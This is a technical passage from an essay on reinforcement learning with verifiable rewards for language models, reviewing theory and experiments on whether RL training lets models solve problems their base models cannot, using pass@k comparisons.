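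The KL penalty is often a weak constraint. Raising a success probability from $s$ to 1 in this way produces a KL divergence of only $\ln(1/s)$, which is 16.1 when $s$ is one in ten million. At the R1-Zero run's coefficient of 0.001, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.016, while the reward rises by nearly 1. A coefficient of 0.1 would constrain the policy much more, because the odds of success would rise by a factor of only about 22,000, which would leave the success probability at 0.2%. With the smaller coefficient, the obstacle is finding a first success, which takes $1/s$ responses on average, or ten million in this example.

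The ideal solution never lowers $s$ on any problem, and $1-(1-s)^k$ increases with $s$, so pass@k cannot fall for any $k$. Several groups, including Wu and colleagues, have nevertheless measured lower pass@k at large $k$ after RLVR. The KL-penalised objective cannot explain this fall by itself, so the cause must be some difference between real training and the ideal.

Several things could make real results differ from those of the ideal update, which multiplies the probability of every correct strategy by the same factor. A correct strategy that never appears in the samples gets no direct reinforcement. Gradient steps also reinforce the more common correct strategies more often. Benchmarks include problems outside the training set, which the formula doesn't cover. Finally, some systems, including *DAPO*, drop the KL penalty. At $\lambda = 0$, a policy that always repeats one correct response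 scores as well as one that keeps them all, so the objective no longer favors keeping the rarer ones.

### A theorem that the formula contradicts

The negative result still appears in later work. In *SAGE*, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) credit Wu and colleagues with a theorem that the empirical support after KL-penalised RLVR lies within that of the reference model. They conclude that conventional algorithms are "fundamentally incapable" of expanding that support. They use the definition of empirical support from the first version of *The Invisible Leash*, which applies a threshold to single responses.

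The same paper also gives the ideal solution derived above, which conflicts with its theorem. Suppose the model solves a problem with a probability of 0.01 and the ideal update raises this to 0.5, making every correct response 50 times as likely. A short correct answer with a probability of 0.00005 then rises to 0.0025 and crosses a threshold of 0.0001, although the theorem rules out such a crossing.

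The theorem assumes that the threshold lies below what a run's samples can detect, presumably because a response too rare to be sampled gets no reinforcement. Shared weights weaken this argument too, and a response too rare to expect in a run can still be sampled by chance. The theorem may well be true for long derivations, but only because no single derivation reaches the threshold before or after training.

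Lee and colleagues use the theorem to motivate a method that multiplies the reference model by a guide function $g(y)$, so that the ideal solution becomes proportional to $g(y)\,q(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$. Their second theorem gives a condition for lifting a chosen correct response $y^*$ above the threshold:

$$g(y^*) > \frac{\epsilon}{\pi_{\text{RLVR}}(y^*)} \times \text{the average of } g \text{ under } \pi_{\text{RLVR}}$$

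Here $\pi_{\text{RLVR}}$ is the solution without the guide. If it gives $y^*$ a probability of $10^{-7}$ and the threshold is $10^{-4}$, the guide function at $y^*$ must be more than 1,000 times its average. The algebra is sound, but it doesn't identify $y^*$. Lee and colleagues accept this and call the theorem an existence result. Their practical guides use signals such as next-token entropy, which can be computed without knowing which responses are correct.

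### How many samples any algorithm needs

If the limit is the amount of sampling and computation required, a better algorithm might still reduce that amount. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, examined this possibility by treating the language model as a source of samples. An algorithm can request a response to a prompt and the reward for a response it has received, but it cannot write its own responses. They count the two kinds of request separately because a reward may require a slow proof checker or a human judge.

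Their policies reweight the base model $q$ with the help of a feature vector $\phi(x,y)$, a list of $d$ numbers that describes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; q(y \mid x)\, e^{\langle \theta,\, \phi(x,y)\rangle/\lambda}$$

Training adjusts only the $d$ weights in $\theta$. This corresponds to a network in which everything except the last layer stays fixed. The goal is to come close to the best KL-penalised policy $\pi^*$, and the quality of the base model enters through the coverage coefficient:

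$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The tiny probabilities of single trajectories cancel in the ratio. When rewards are only right or wrong, $\pi^*$ multiplies the probability of every correct response to a prompt by the same factor, which is close to $1/s$ when the penalty is weak. $C$ is then about 1,000 if the model solves the hardest prompt once in a thousand attempts, however long the solutions are. Because $C$ is a maximum, a single prompt that the model almost never solves can make it enormous, even if the model does well on all the others.

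Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm which works on every problem of this kind either checks at least an eighth of all possible responses, or draws a number of samples at least on the order of

$$\min\left\{ e^{\lambda^2 d/2},\; e^{1/(2\lambda)},\; C \right\}$$

$C$ is the smallest of the three when there are enough features and the penalty is weak. The proof uses a hard case in which a single hidden response earns the high reward and the base model rarely produces it. A reweighted policy is also unlikely to produce it unless $\theta$ points almost exactly in the right direction. The algorithm can either search through directions, whose number grows exponentially with $d$, or draw about $C$ responses from the base model to find the hidden one. The bound holds even if the algorithm can sample from any reweighted policy, not only the base model.

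No choice of rewards, bonuses or update rule can beat this bound on every problem, but a particular problem can be much easier than the worst one. The hard case has only one prompt, so the algorithm has no easier problems from which to learn the right direction. The theorem also doesn't cover an algorithm that receives a solution from elsewhere, since such an algorithm no longer depends on the model's samples.

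But good exploration can reduce the number of reward checks. Ordinary online training needs about $C$ of them because it checks every response it samples. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm needs far fewer when $C$ is large. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but requests rewards for a pair only if the difference between the two responses' features points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. The number of such pairs stays small, no matter how many responses the algorithm draws.

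In its second phase, SpannerSampling fits a linear reward estimate to the rewards it has collected. It draws responses from the base model and accepts each with a probability that rises with its estimated reward. Where the first phase provided too little information, it does not use the estimate, so that unreliable values cannot dominate the selection. It checks the accepted responses, refits the estimate and repeats. The number of reward checks depends on the number of features, the penalty and the required accuracy, but not on $C$. The number of samples still grows in proportion to $C$, as the lower bound requires.

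Unlike an ordinary trained model, the finished policy may have to sample on the order of $C$ responses from the base model and filter them to answer each question. An RLVR model that has learned to solve a problem needs only one response.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, in their framework, changing the training objective cannot replace this filtering. They consider algorithms that explore only with policies of the form $\pi_\theta$ and return one of them. Adding an exploration bonus to the training objective gives an algorithm of this type. No such algorithm can both use few reward checks and run in polynomial time on every problem, even if the running time is allowed to grow polynomially with $C$. The result does not apply to SpannerSampling because its filtered distribution is not of the form $\pi_\theta$ for any $\theta$.

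This matters most where checks take a lot of time or compute. Comparing a final number with the known answer takes almost no compute next to generating the response, and ordinary RLVR already checks every sample. The theorem doesn't cover algorithms that make that many checks, so it doesn't show that bonuses are useless in practice.

### Checking the end or every step

Whether $1/s$ is a thousand or ten billion depends largely on how many things must go right in a row. For example, a lock might have ten steps, each with ten possible settings, only one of them correct. If the lock gives no feedback until the end, a random attempt opens it with probability $10^{-10}$, so opening it takes $10^{10}$ tries on average. If it clicks after every correct setting, each step takes ten tries on average and the whole lock takes about 100. A person who never repeats a failed setting needs about half as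 many tries in each case, 5 billion without the clicks and 55 with them.

| The lock gives a sign after | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| all ten steps | 10,000,000,000 |
| every five steps | 200,000 |
| every two steps | 500 |
| every step | 100 |

If a combination lock also clicks when the first half of the combination is right, almost all of the attempts needed to open it are eliminated. The person opening the lock must remember which settings clicked. Training does the equivalent for a model by raising the probability of the steps that earned a reward.

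*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves results of this kind for a simplified language model. The model's responses have $N$ tokens, each from a vocabulary of $k$, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. At every position, some ideal setting of the weights gives the correct token a higher score than any other token, by a margin of at least $\gamma$. A smaller margin makes the task harder.

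With a reward only for the complete response, the cost depends on the probability $\alpha$ that the base model gives to the correct one. To bring that probability up to $1-\varepsilon$, a variant of REINFORCE needs a number of reward checks on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

leaving aside logarithmic factors. The two terms add up because this variant first tries the current policy and falls back on the base model only if that fails. If the algorithm always samples from a fixed mixture of the base model and random tokens, the guarantee contains their product instead. For $\alpha = 0.001$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the sum is 1,100 and the product is 100,000. Sampling from the improving policy therefore saves a great deal once successes have begun, though it doesn't shorten the wait for the first ones.

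Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile for a collection of prompts. They rank the prompts by how likely the base model is to produce the correct response. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the quantile is the probability at a share $\varepsilon$ from the bottom of the ranking. Suppose the probability is 0.1 for 90% of the prompts, 0.001 for 6% and $10^{-20}$ for the remaining 4%. The quantile for an error of 5% is 0.001, so the number of checks required includes a factor of 1,000. For an error of 3%, the algorithm must also solve some of the last group, and the factor rises to $10^{20}$. If the base model does no better on that group than random tokens, the factor is $k^N$, which grows exponentially with the response length $N$. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu show that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

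They add a similar result about the base model. If there are too few labelled examples for supervised training to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, any training method can, in the worst case, leave the hardest prompts at the level of random guessing. With many more examples, supervised training reaches that error without reinforcement learning. This leaves hardly any middle ground in which RLVR would help. Real models differ sharply from this. The small mathematics model that Xiong and colleagues tested solved about three times as many problems with 256 attempts as with one, so a large share of the problems lay in that middle ground.

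A process reward judges the intermediate steps, like the clicks in the lock. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu let the algorithm check after each token whether the response is correct so far. It tries tokens at one position until the check accepts one, then moves to the next. In the worst case, the number of checks required falls from the order of $(k^N + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$ to $(Nk + 1/\varepsilon)/\gamma^2$. For the lock, with $k = N = 10$, $k^N$ is ten billion and $Nk$ is 100. The base model needs a reasonable chance of producing the next correct token after a correct beginning, rather than the whole response. In their experiments, when the correct response to a prompt started with a probability near zero, that probability stayed near zero with outcome rewards and rose with process rewards.

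Foster and colleagues reach a related result without relying on a step-by-step verifier. Their algorithm can return to any partial response and continue from there. If a model that writes one token at a time can represent the best policy, and the features are suitable, a coverage coefficient for single tokens replaces the one for whole responses. The algorithm can then learn which partial responses are promising, which gives it something like step-by-step feedback.

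These formulas assume a single correct response, which limits how directly they apply to language models. If $\alpha$ is the probability of one exact text, such as the earlier response of 1,000 tokens, the formulas require some $10^{46}$ checks for a problem that the model already solves half the time. The success probability $s$ is the natural replacement for $\alpha$, although the proofs do not cover it. Likewise, the exponent should count the decisions that matter, not the tokens. If a solution depends on ten choices, each with a one-in-ten chance of being right, and the rest is routine, then $s$ is $10^{-10}$, whether the text has 200 tokens or 20,000.

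The same assumption makes process rewards look easier to provide than they are. If only one response is correct, the beginning of an attempt either matches it or does not. In a real proof, a step can be true and lead nowhere, and a mistaken step may be corrected a few lines later. Suppose three settings click at each step of the lock, but only one sequence opens it. The clicks then leave $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ sequences to try, which is far fewer than ten billion but still far more than 100. To reach 100, the verifier would have to identify which partial solutions can still succeed, and for a hard problem that can be nearly as difficult as solving it. Developers can train a model to estimate this, but the policy may then learn to exploit the model's errors, as with any learned reward.

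## Do trained models solve problems that their base models cannot?

In theory, RLVR can bring new problems within a model's practical reach. To find out how often it does, researchers test a base model and its trained version on the same problems, with hundreds or thousands of attempts at each. If training adds to what the model can solve, the trained version should solve more problems however many attempts both get. In the best-known comparisons, the trained version solves more when each model gets one attempt per problem, but the base model solves more when both get many.

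### The crossing curves

For their mathematics tests, Yue and colleagues used four pretrained models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The open project SimpleRL-Zoo had already trained a version of each with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Yue and colleagues compared each base model with its trained version on six problem sets, from the school-level GSM8K to the AIME. They drew 128 samples per problem on most of the larger sets and 1,024 on the small ones.

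The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts. Two models from other projects, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points above their base models on the 2024 AIME but still fell behind as attempts increased. On the same 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

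How far a trained model falls behind its base model depends on how long it trains. In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. Three other algorithms in this experiment ended slightly above the base model at k = 256, with scores between 69.2% and 69.7%, so the base model does not always lead even in Yue and colleagues' own data. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports a similar pattern late in training. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two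 benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model could already produce all of the trained model's reasoning. They sampled 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems and computed every response's perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of a text's token probabilities, so more probable text has lower perplexity. The trained model's responses had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own responses, so they were typical of what the base model writes.

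But perplexity averages over the whole response, so a few decisive tokens can have little effect on it. Suppose a base model gives 990 of a response's 1,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, and the other ten, which determine the key steps of the solution, a probability of 0.1. The perplexity is 1.14, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9. Yet the model would sample all ten key tokens only once in ten billion attempts. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model could plausibly have written most of the text, but not that it could find the solution.

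### Longer training on more kinds of problem

The strongest early case for the opposite view was ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which researchers at NVIDIA published in 2025. They claimed in their paper's title that such training "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, the NVIDIA researchers suspected that earlier experiments had covered only one field, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. The NVIDIA researchers reported new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged losses in pass@k.

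Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scaling Up RL* how they trained the ProRL model. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1. The training set had about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used GRPO with dynamic sampling, a small KL penalty and a temperature of 1.2, which kept the responses varied. When progress stalled or scores dropped, they replaced the reference model with the current policy and restarted the optimiser. The eight successive runs took about 16,000 GPU hours, or three weeks on 32 GPUs.

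Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on the puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting. The original model failed even simple arithmetic tasks because it put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. On some of the harder puzzle types, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute this to missing skills or background knowledge, and suggest adding fine-tuning data to address it.

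ProRL could raise pass@1 without solving any problems that its base model never could. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested question by question whether it solves any such problems. They allowed up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the other questions, with half as many for the largest models. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it, and as lost if only the base model did.

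| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Even two identical models would show some gains and losses, because a rare success can appear in one set of samples and not the other, but gains and losses would be about equally common. Of the 223 questions that changed for ProRL, 175 were losses. Chance alone would give about 112, with a standard deviation of 7 if the questions are independent, so 175 is far more than chance would explain. The 23 losses and 16 gains of Phi-4-reasoning-plus are compatible with no net change.

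Only 9 of ProRL's 48 gains were in mathematics, and some of its losses were not failures of reasoning. In the first version of ProRL, 26 of the 163 lost questions came from SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where 2,048 attempts give a model many chances to guess correctly.

The tally leaves out the logic puzzles, which ProRL had trained on and where its gains were largest. Wu and colleagues tested these separately, after changing the prompts and the answer extraction so that formatting held the base model back less. In one puzzle, graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same colour.

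| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| One-row grid patterns (arc_1d) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

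On the hard graph-colouring puzzles, training made rare successes nearly certain, but the trained model solved no puzzle that the base model couldn't solve in 2,048 attempts. On the version with 20 points, ProRL stayed ahead throughout, but the base model's success rate rose from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096, and it might well catch up with more. Boxnet is better evidence of a lasting gain, because ProRL still led by about 15 percentage points after 16,384 attempts. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model can perform many of the individual operations such tasks need but seldom combines them into a complete answer, and that rewards make it do so more reliably.

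They also measured the probability that each model assigned to solutions written by stronger models. On AIME problems that only the base model had solved, the perplexity of solutions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. On competition problems that only ProRL had solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. This supports the view that some of the gains and losses reflect real changes in the model, though perplexity has the same weakness as any average over tokens.

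### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, the base model's lead at large k could come partly from lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the correct answer within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Training that replaced guessing with a fixed line of reasoning could therefore lower pass@k without reducing the model's ability.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution for five of six problems, leaving aside one unclear case,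 and the trained model for four of six. These checks show that the base model's rare correct answers often come from sound reasoning, but there were too few AIME problems to show which model can solve more.

One of the two base-model solutions that they print as correct also illustrates the difficulty. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation but adds the four ownership counts to 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73.

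Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It works like pass@k, except that a response counts only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. There were too many solutions to read by hand, so a language model with 8 billion parameters judged the reasoning in each response several times. Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept the reasoning if any, most or all of the judgements were positive.

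Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model on up to 1,024 attempts. Ordinary pass@k showed the familiar pattern, in which the base model catches up with the trained model and even overtakes it. With CoT-Pass@K, DAPO-32B stayed clearly ahead at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended, so the model can't have memorised the answers. The advantage was less apparent on the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model solved most problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, where Yue and colleagues had found the 9-point gap with a different trained model, DAPO-32B showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers, since *DAPO*'s training problems all had whole-number answers.

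The judge's errors also matter more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer 20 times in 1,024 attempts, always by faulty reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts one such response in ten. There is then an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Requiring several positive judgements reduces this problem, but a strict judge may reject a sound solution that skips steps, and a base model hasn't been trained to write complete solutions. The AIME results show that guessing accounts for part of the base model's lead, but they come from one pair of models and 60 problems, so they don't show that guessing accounts for all of the lead.

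Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. On three programming benchmarks, Yue and colleagues again found that base models overtook trained ones when given enough attempts. In the part of LiveCodeBench for which they list the solved problems, the trained model solved one problem that the base model didn't, and failed four that the base model solved. According to Wen and colleagues, AceReason-Nemotron's developers reported that their trained model kept its advantage on a newer version of LiveCodeBench, and concluded that base models are probably guessing on other benchmarks. But when Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model and its base 2,048 attempts at each of the 131 problems in that version, the base model solved 64.1% and the trained one 63.4%, a difference of one problem. Guessing therefore can't explain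 the whole pattern, though the larger models' gains and losses in programming are nearly equal.

### What a run of failures can show

When a base model fails all $n$ attempts at a problem that its trained version solves, the base model's success probability may still have been high enough for ordinary training to find a success. The 95% upper bound on that probability is about $3/n$.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on success probability | Chance of a success in a group of 16 at that bound |
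|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.023 | 31% |
| 1,024 | 0.0029 | 4.6% |
| 8,192 | 0.00037 | 0.6% |

A problem that the base model fails 128 times could thus still produce a success in nearly a third of GRPO groups, so a trained model that solves it hasn't necessarily learned anything unusual. After 8,192 failures, the claim that the base model cannot solve the problem is much stronger, though still not conclusive.

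Sampling more attempts also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If it wrongly accepts one in 10,000 incorrect responses, a model that can't solve a problem still has a 56% chance of passing it within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare errors of this kind can affect their counts.

Small benchmarks add to the uncertainty. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. With 8,192 attempts, the base model solved 93.3% of the 2024 problems and the first version of ProRL solved 83.3%. The base model solved three problems that ProRL did not, and ProRL solved none that the base model did not. If each of these three differences were equally likely to favor either model, all three would favor the same model a quarter of the time. Crossings that recur over thousands of problems are much better evidence than a large gap on one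 AIME.

A high pass@k is also weak evidence that a model is useful. Success probabilities of 0.001 and 0.9 per attempt both give a pass@8,192 of practically 100%, so the measure barely changes when training raises a model from 0.001 to 0.9. Someone who uses the model without a verifier to pick out the correct answer would get correct answers far more often after that training.

### Retests in 2026

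Most published comparisons of pass@k curves for base and trained models don't test statistically whether the curves cross. Separate error bars at each k are not enough, because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same samples and their errors tend to be correlated. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) uses a confidence band for the whole difference between the two curves. A crossing counts as established only if, according to the band, the trained model is ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one.

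Yang first applied this test to nine public models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the earlier study. With typical limits on response length, only one passed, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for running several tests. A failed test means only that the samples were inconclusive about whether the curves cross.

The length limit strongly affected whether the curves crossed. A response that reaches the limit without giving an answer counts as wrong, and base models often write longer responses than trained models. At 8,000 tokens, the base model of DeepScaleR-1.5B, another model trained by RLVR, ran out of space on 31% of its responses, compared with 12% for the trained model, and the curves did not cross. At 32,000 tokens, the curves crossed clearly on the same problems because more of the base model's long solutions could finish.

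Yang then assembled 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, allowed 32,000 tokens and drew 128 samples per problem. ProRL and DeepScaleR, both with 1.5 billion parameters, fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts. Yang did not establish a loss for the AceReason and Skywork models with 7 billion parameters. This is compatible with the losses Wu and colleagues counted for the same two models, because 128 samples miss most successes that occur only once in thousands of attempts. They found that with 8,192 attempts, Skywork-OR1-7B lost 31 of the 675 problems in OlympiadBench and gained none.

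Yang's most informative result is that training can have opposite effects on problems that the base model solves equally often. The base model solved each of two 2024 AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Splitting the samples into halves gave the same contrast, so it was not an accident of sampling. Across the models Yang studied, hard problems became easier on average. The losses at large k came from the 2% to 3% of previously solved problems that the trained model no longer solved at all. On these, it nearly always finished its response and gave the same wrong answer, often the base model's most frequent answer. Most of these problems remained unsolved even when Yang supplied up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

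An example shows how such a split can both raise pass@1 and lower pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems with a probability of 0.01, and training raises that probability to 0.07 for the first problem and lowers it to 0.0001 for the second. Average pass@1 more than triples, from 1% to 3.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. Pass@256 on the first problem was already 92%, so it could rise only slightly, while on the second it drops to 2.5%.

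The ideal solution under a KL penalty never lowers the success probability on any problem, but it treats each problem separately. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) presents a theory in which problems share a set of strategies and training reweights those strategies for all problems at once. Suppose strategy A solves nine of ten problems, strategy B solves only the tenth, and the base model uses B 5% of the time. If training makes A 3,000 times as likely relative to B, the share of B drops to about 0.002%. The base model would almost certainly solve the tenth problem within 256 attempts, while the trained model would have less than a 1% chance of doing so. A real model can choose its strategy according to the problem, so the effect should be weaker in practice. The measurements so far also don't support the title's claim that "every" gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k. ProRL, for example,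 has a lasting lead on boxnet.

Yang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four variants of GRPO and took 4,096 samples on each of 3,000 new problems. This tested larger k while keeping the training data and starting model the same. All four trained models fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A model that Yang fine-tuned on supplied solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

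The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters. The comparisons that make thousands of attempts per problem stop at 14 billion, and the evidence on prolonged training across several fields comes from ProRL, which uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of the studies compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its pretrained base model in this way, or covers a flagship model of 2026. The amount of sampling required is a serious obstacle. Drawing 8,192 responses per problem from each of two models on 1,000 problems takes about 16 million responses, three times as many as DeepSeek-AI generated in the whole R1-Zero training run.

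## How can a problem become solvable during training?

A model uses the same weights for every problem, so reinforcing its successes on easier problems can raise its chance of solving a hard problem above the base model's, even if it has never solved that problem. Once the chance is high enough, a group of samples is likely to include a first success, which training can then reinforce directly.

### How practice on easier problems helps

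Suppose one training step of size $\eta$ follows the gradient for an easy problem E. For a small step, the success probability on a hard problem H changes by about

$$\Delta s_H \approx \eta\, \nabla s_E \cdot \nabla s_H = \eta\, s_H \left(\nabla s_E \cdot \nabla \ln s_H\right)$$

The product is positive if the weight changes that help with E also help with H, and negative if they hurt performance on H. The formula doesn't require a sampled success on H. However, because of the factor $s_H$ on the right, practice multiplies a small probability rather than adding a fixed amount to it, so an extremely rare success needs a lot of related practice to become common.

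For example, a problem might need two steps, each of which the model gets right 1% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. If the training set also contains simpler problems that need only one of the steps, practice on these might raise the model's success rate on each step to 50%.

| | Each step | Whole problem | Groups of 16 with a success |
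|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 1% | 0.01% | 0.16% (1 in 625) |
| After practice | 50% | 25% | 99% |

The success probability on the whole problem rises 2,500-fold before the model trains on it. The model can learn from the simpler problems from the start, because even with a 1% success probability, 15% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success.

Training only on the whole problem is much slower than practising each step separately, because a correct first step earns a reward only if the second step is also correct. In the two-outcome model of the slow start, a step with success probability $a$ improves at the speed $a^2(1-a)^2$ when practised separately. If training uses only the whole problem and the two steps start out equally likely to succeed, each improves at the speed $a^3(1-a)^2$. Raising a step's success probability from 1% to 50% takes 108 units of time with separate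 practice and about 5,200 with training on the whole problem.

The advantage grows with the number of steps. If a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one right, its probability of success is $10^{-20}$, and no training run would sample a solution. At 50% per step, the probability is about 1 in 1,000. Foster and colleagues' lower bound doesn't rule out this improvement, because it comes from a case without easier problems.

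### Experiments with known pretraining data

With most public models, outside researchers can't tell which skills the pretraining data covered. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models (100 million parameters) on 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems. Each problem is a network of arithmetic operations presented as a story, for instance about animals in a zoo. The pretraining problems needed 2 to 10 operations. A response counted as correct only if both its intermediate steps and its final answer matched the reference solution, which excludes most lucky guesses.

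They then trained copies of the model with GRPO on problems of different lengths. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever lengths they trained on, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could sometimes solve, raised pass@128 on problems of that length. It also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were not in the training set and on which the base model's accuracy was close to zero. The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%, and the gains disappeared when the training problems were too far beyond the pretraining range.

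Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve only on problems at the model's "edge of competence", which are difficult but not out of reach. They suggest that Yue and colleagues found no such gains because pretraining had already covered the standard mathematics and programming benchmarks. This could explain why pass@k didn't rise at large k, but not why it fell.

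A second experiment varied how much of a new type of story the model saw during pretraining. The pretraining data included problems of every length in a familiar type of story, but only problems with two operations in the new type. The reinforcement learning stage used both types equally, with 2 to 20 operations. When the new type made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills transferred, even to problems with 20 operations. One percent is a small share, but it amounted to 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens.

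### Partial credit and sudden learning

If the model has no easier problems to learn from, a more detailed reward on the hard ones can play a similar role. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with DELTA, a collection of programming tasks. One group of tasks is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. They invented a new text format for the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions in that format during pretraining. In the puzzles for their main experiment, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours.

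The base model, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles. GRPO made no progress when the verifier rewarded only factories that passed every test. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each factory for the share of tests it passed. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps, when fewer than 0.01% of the model's factories passed every test. After the researchers switched to the pass/fail reward, the share of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

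Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a term for sudden learning after a long period of apparent failure, and interpret it as the moment the model discovers the key strategy. But the model was probably learning during the flat period too. Each step used 768 responses, so even a success rate of 0.01% would produce about 35 successes over 450 steps. The puzzles are also very similar, so solving one helps the model solve others. The slow start described earlier produces the same kind of curve without any sudden discovery. In the two-outcome model, a policy that starts at a 0.1% success rate stays below 1% for 89% of the time it takes to reach 50%. A measurement that can't distinguish 0.01% from 0.5% would show a long plateau followed by a jump.

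The result still shows that a model can learn a task even if it first fails all 128 attempts at each test puzzle, or 12,800 attempts in total. It also shows how much the reward matters, since the failed run used the same model, puzzles and final pass/fail reward.

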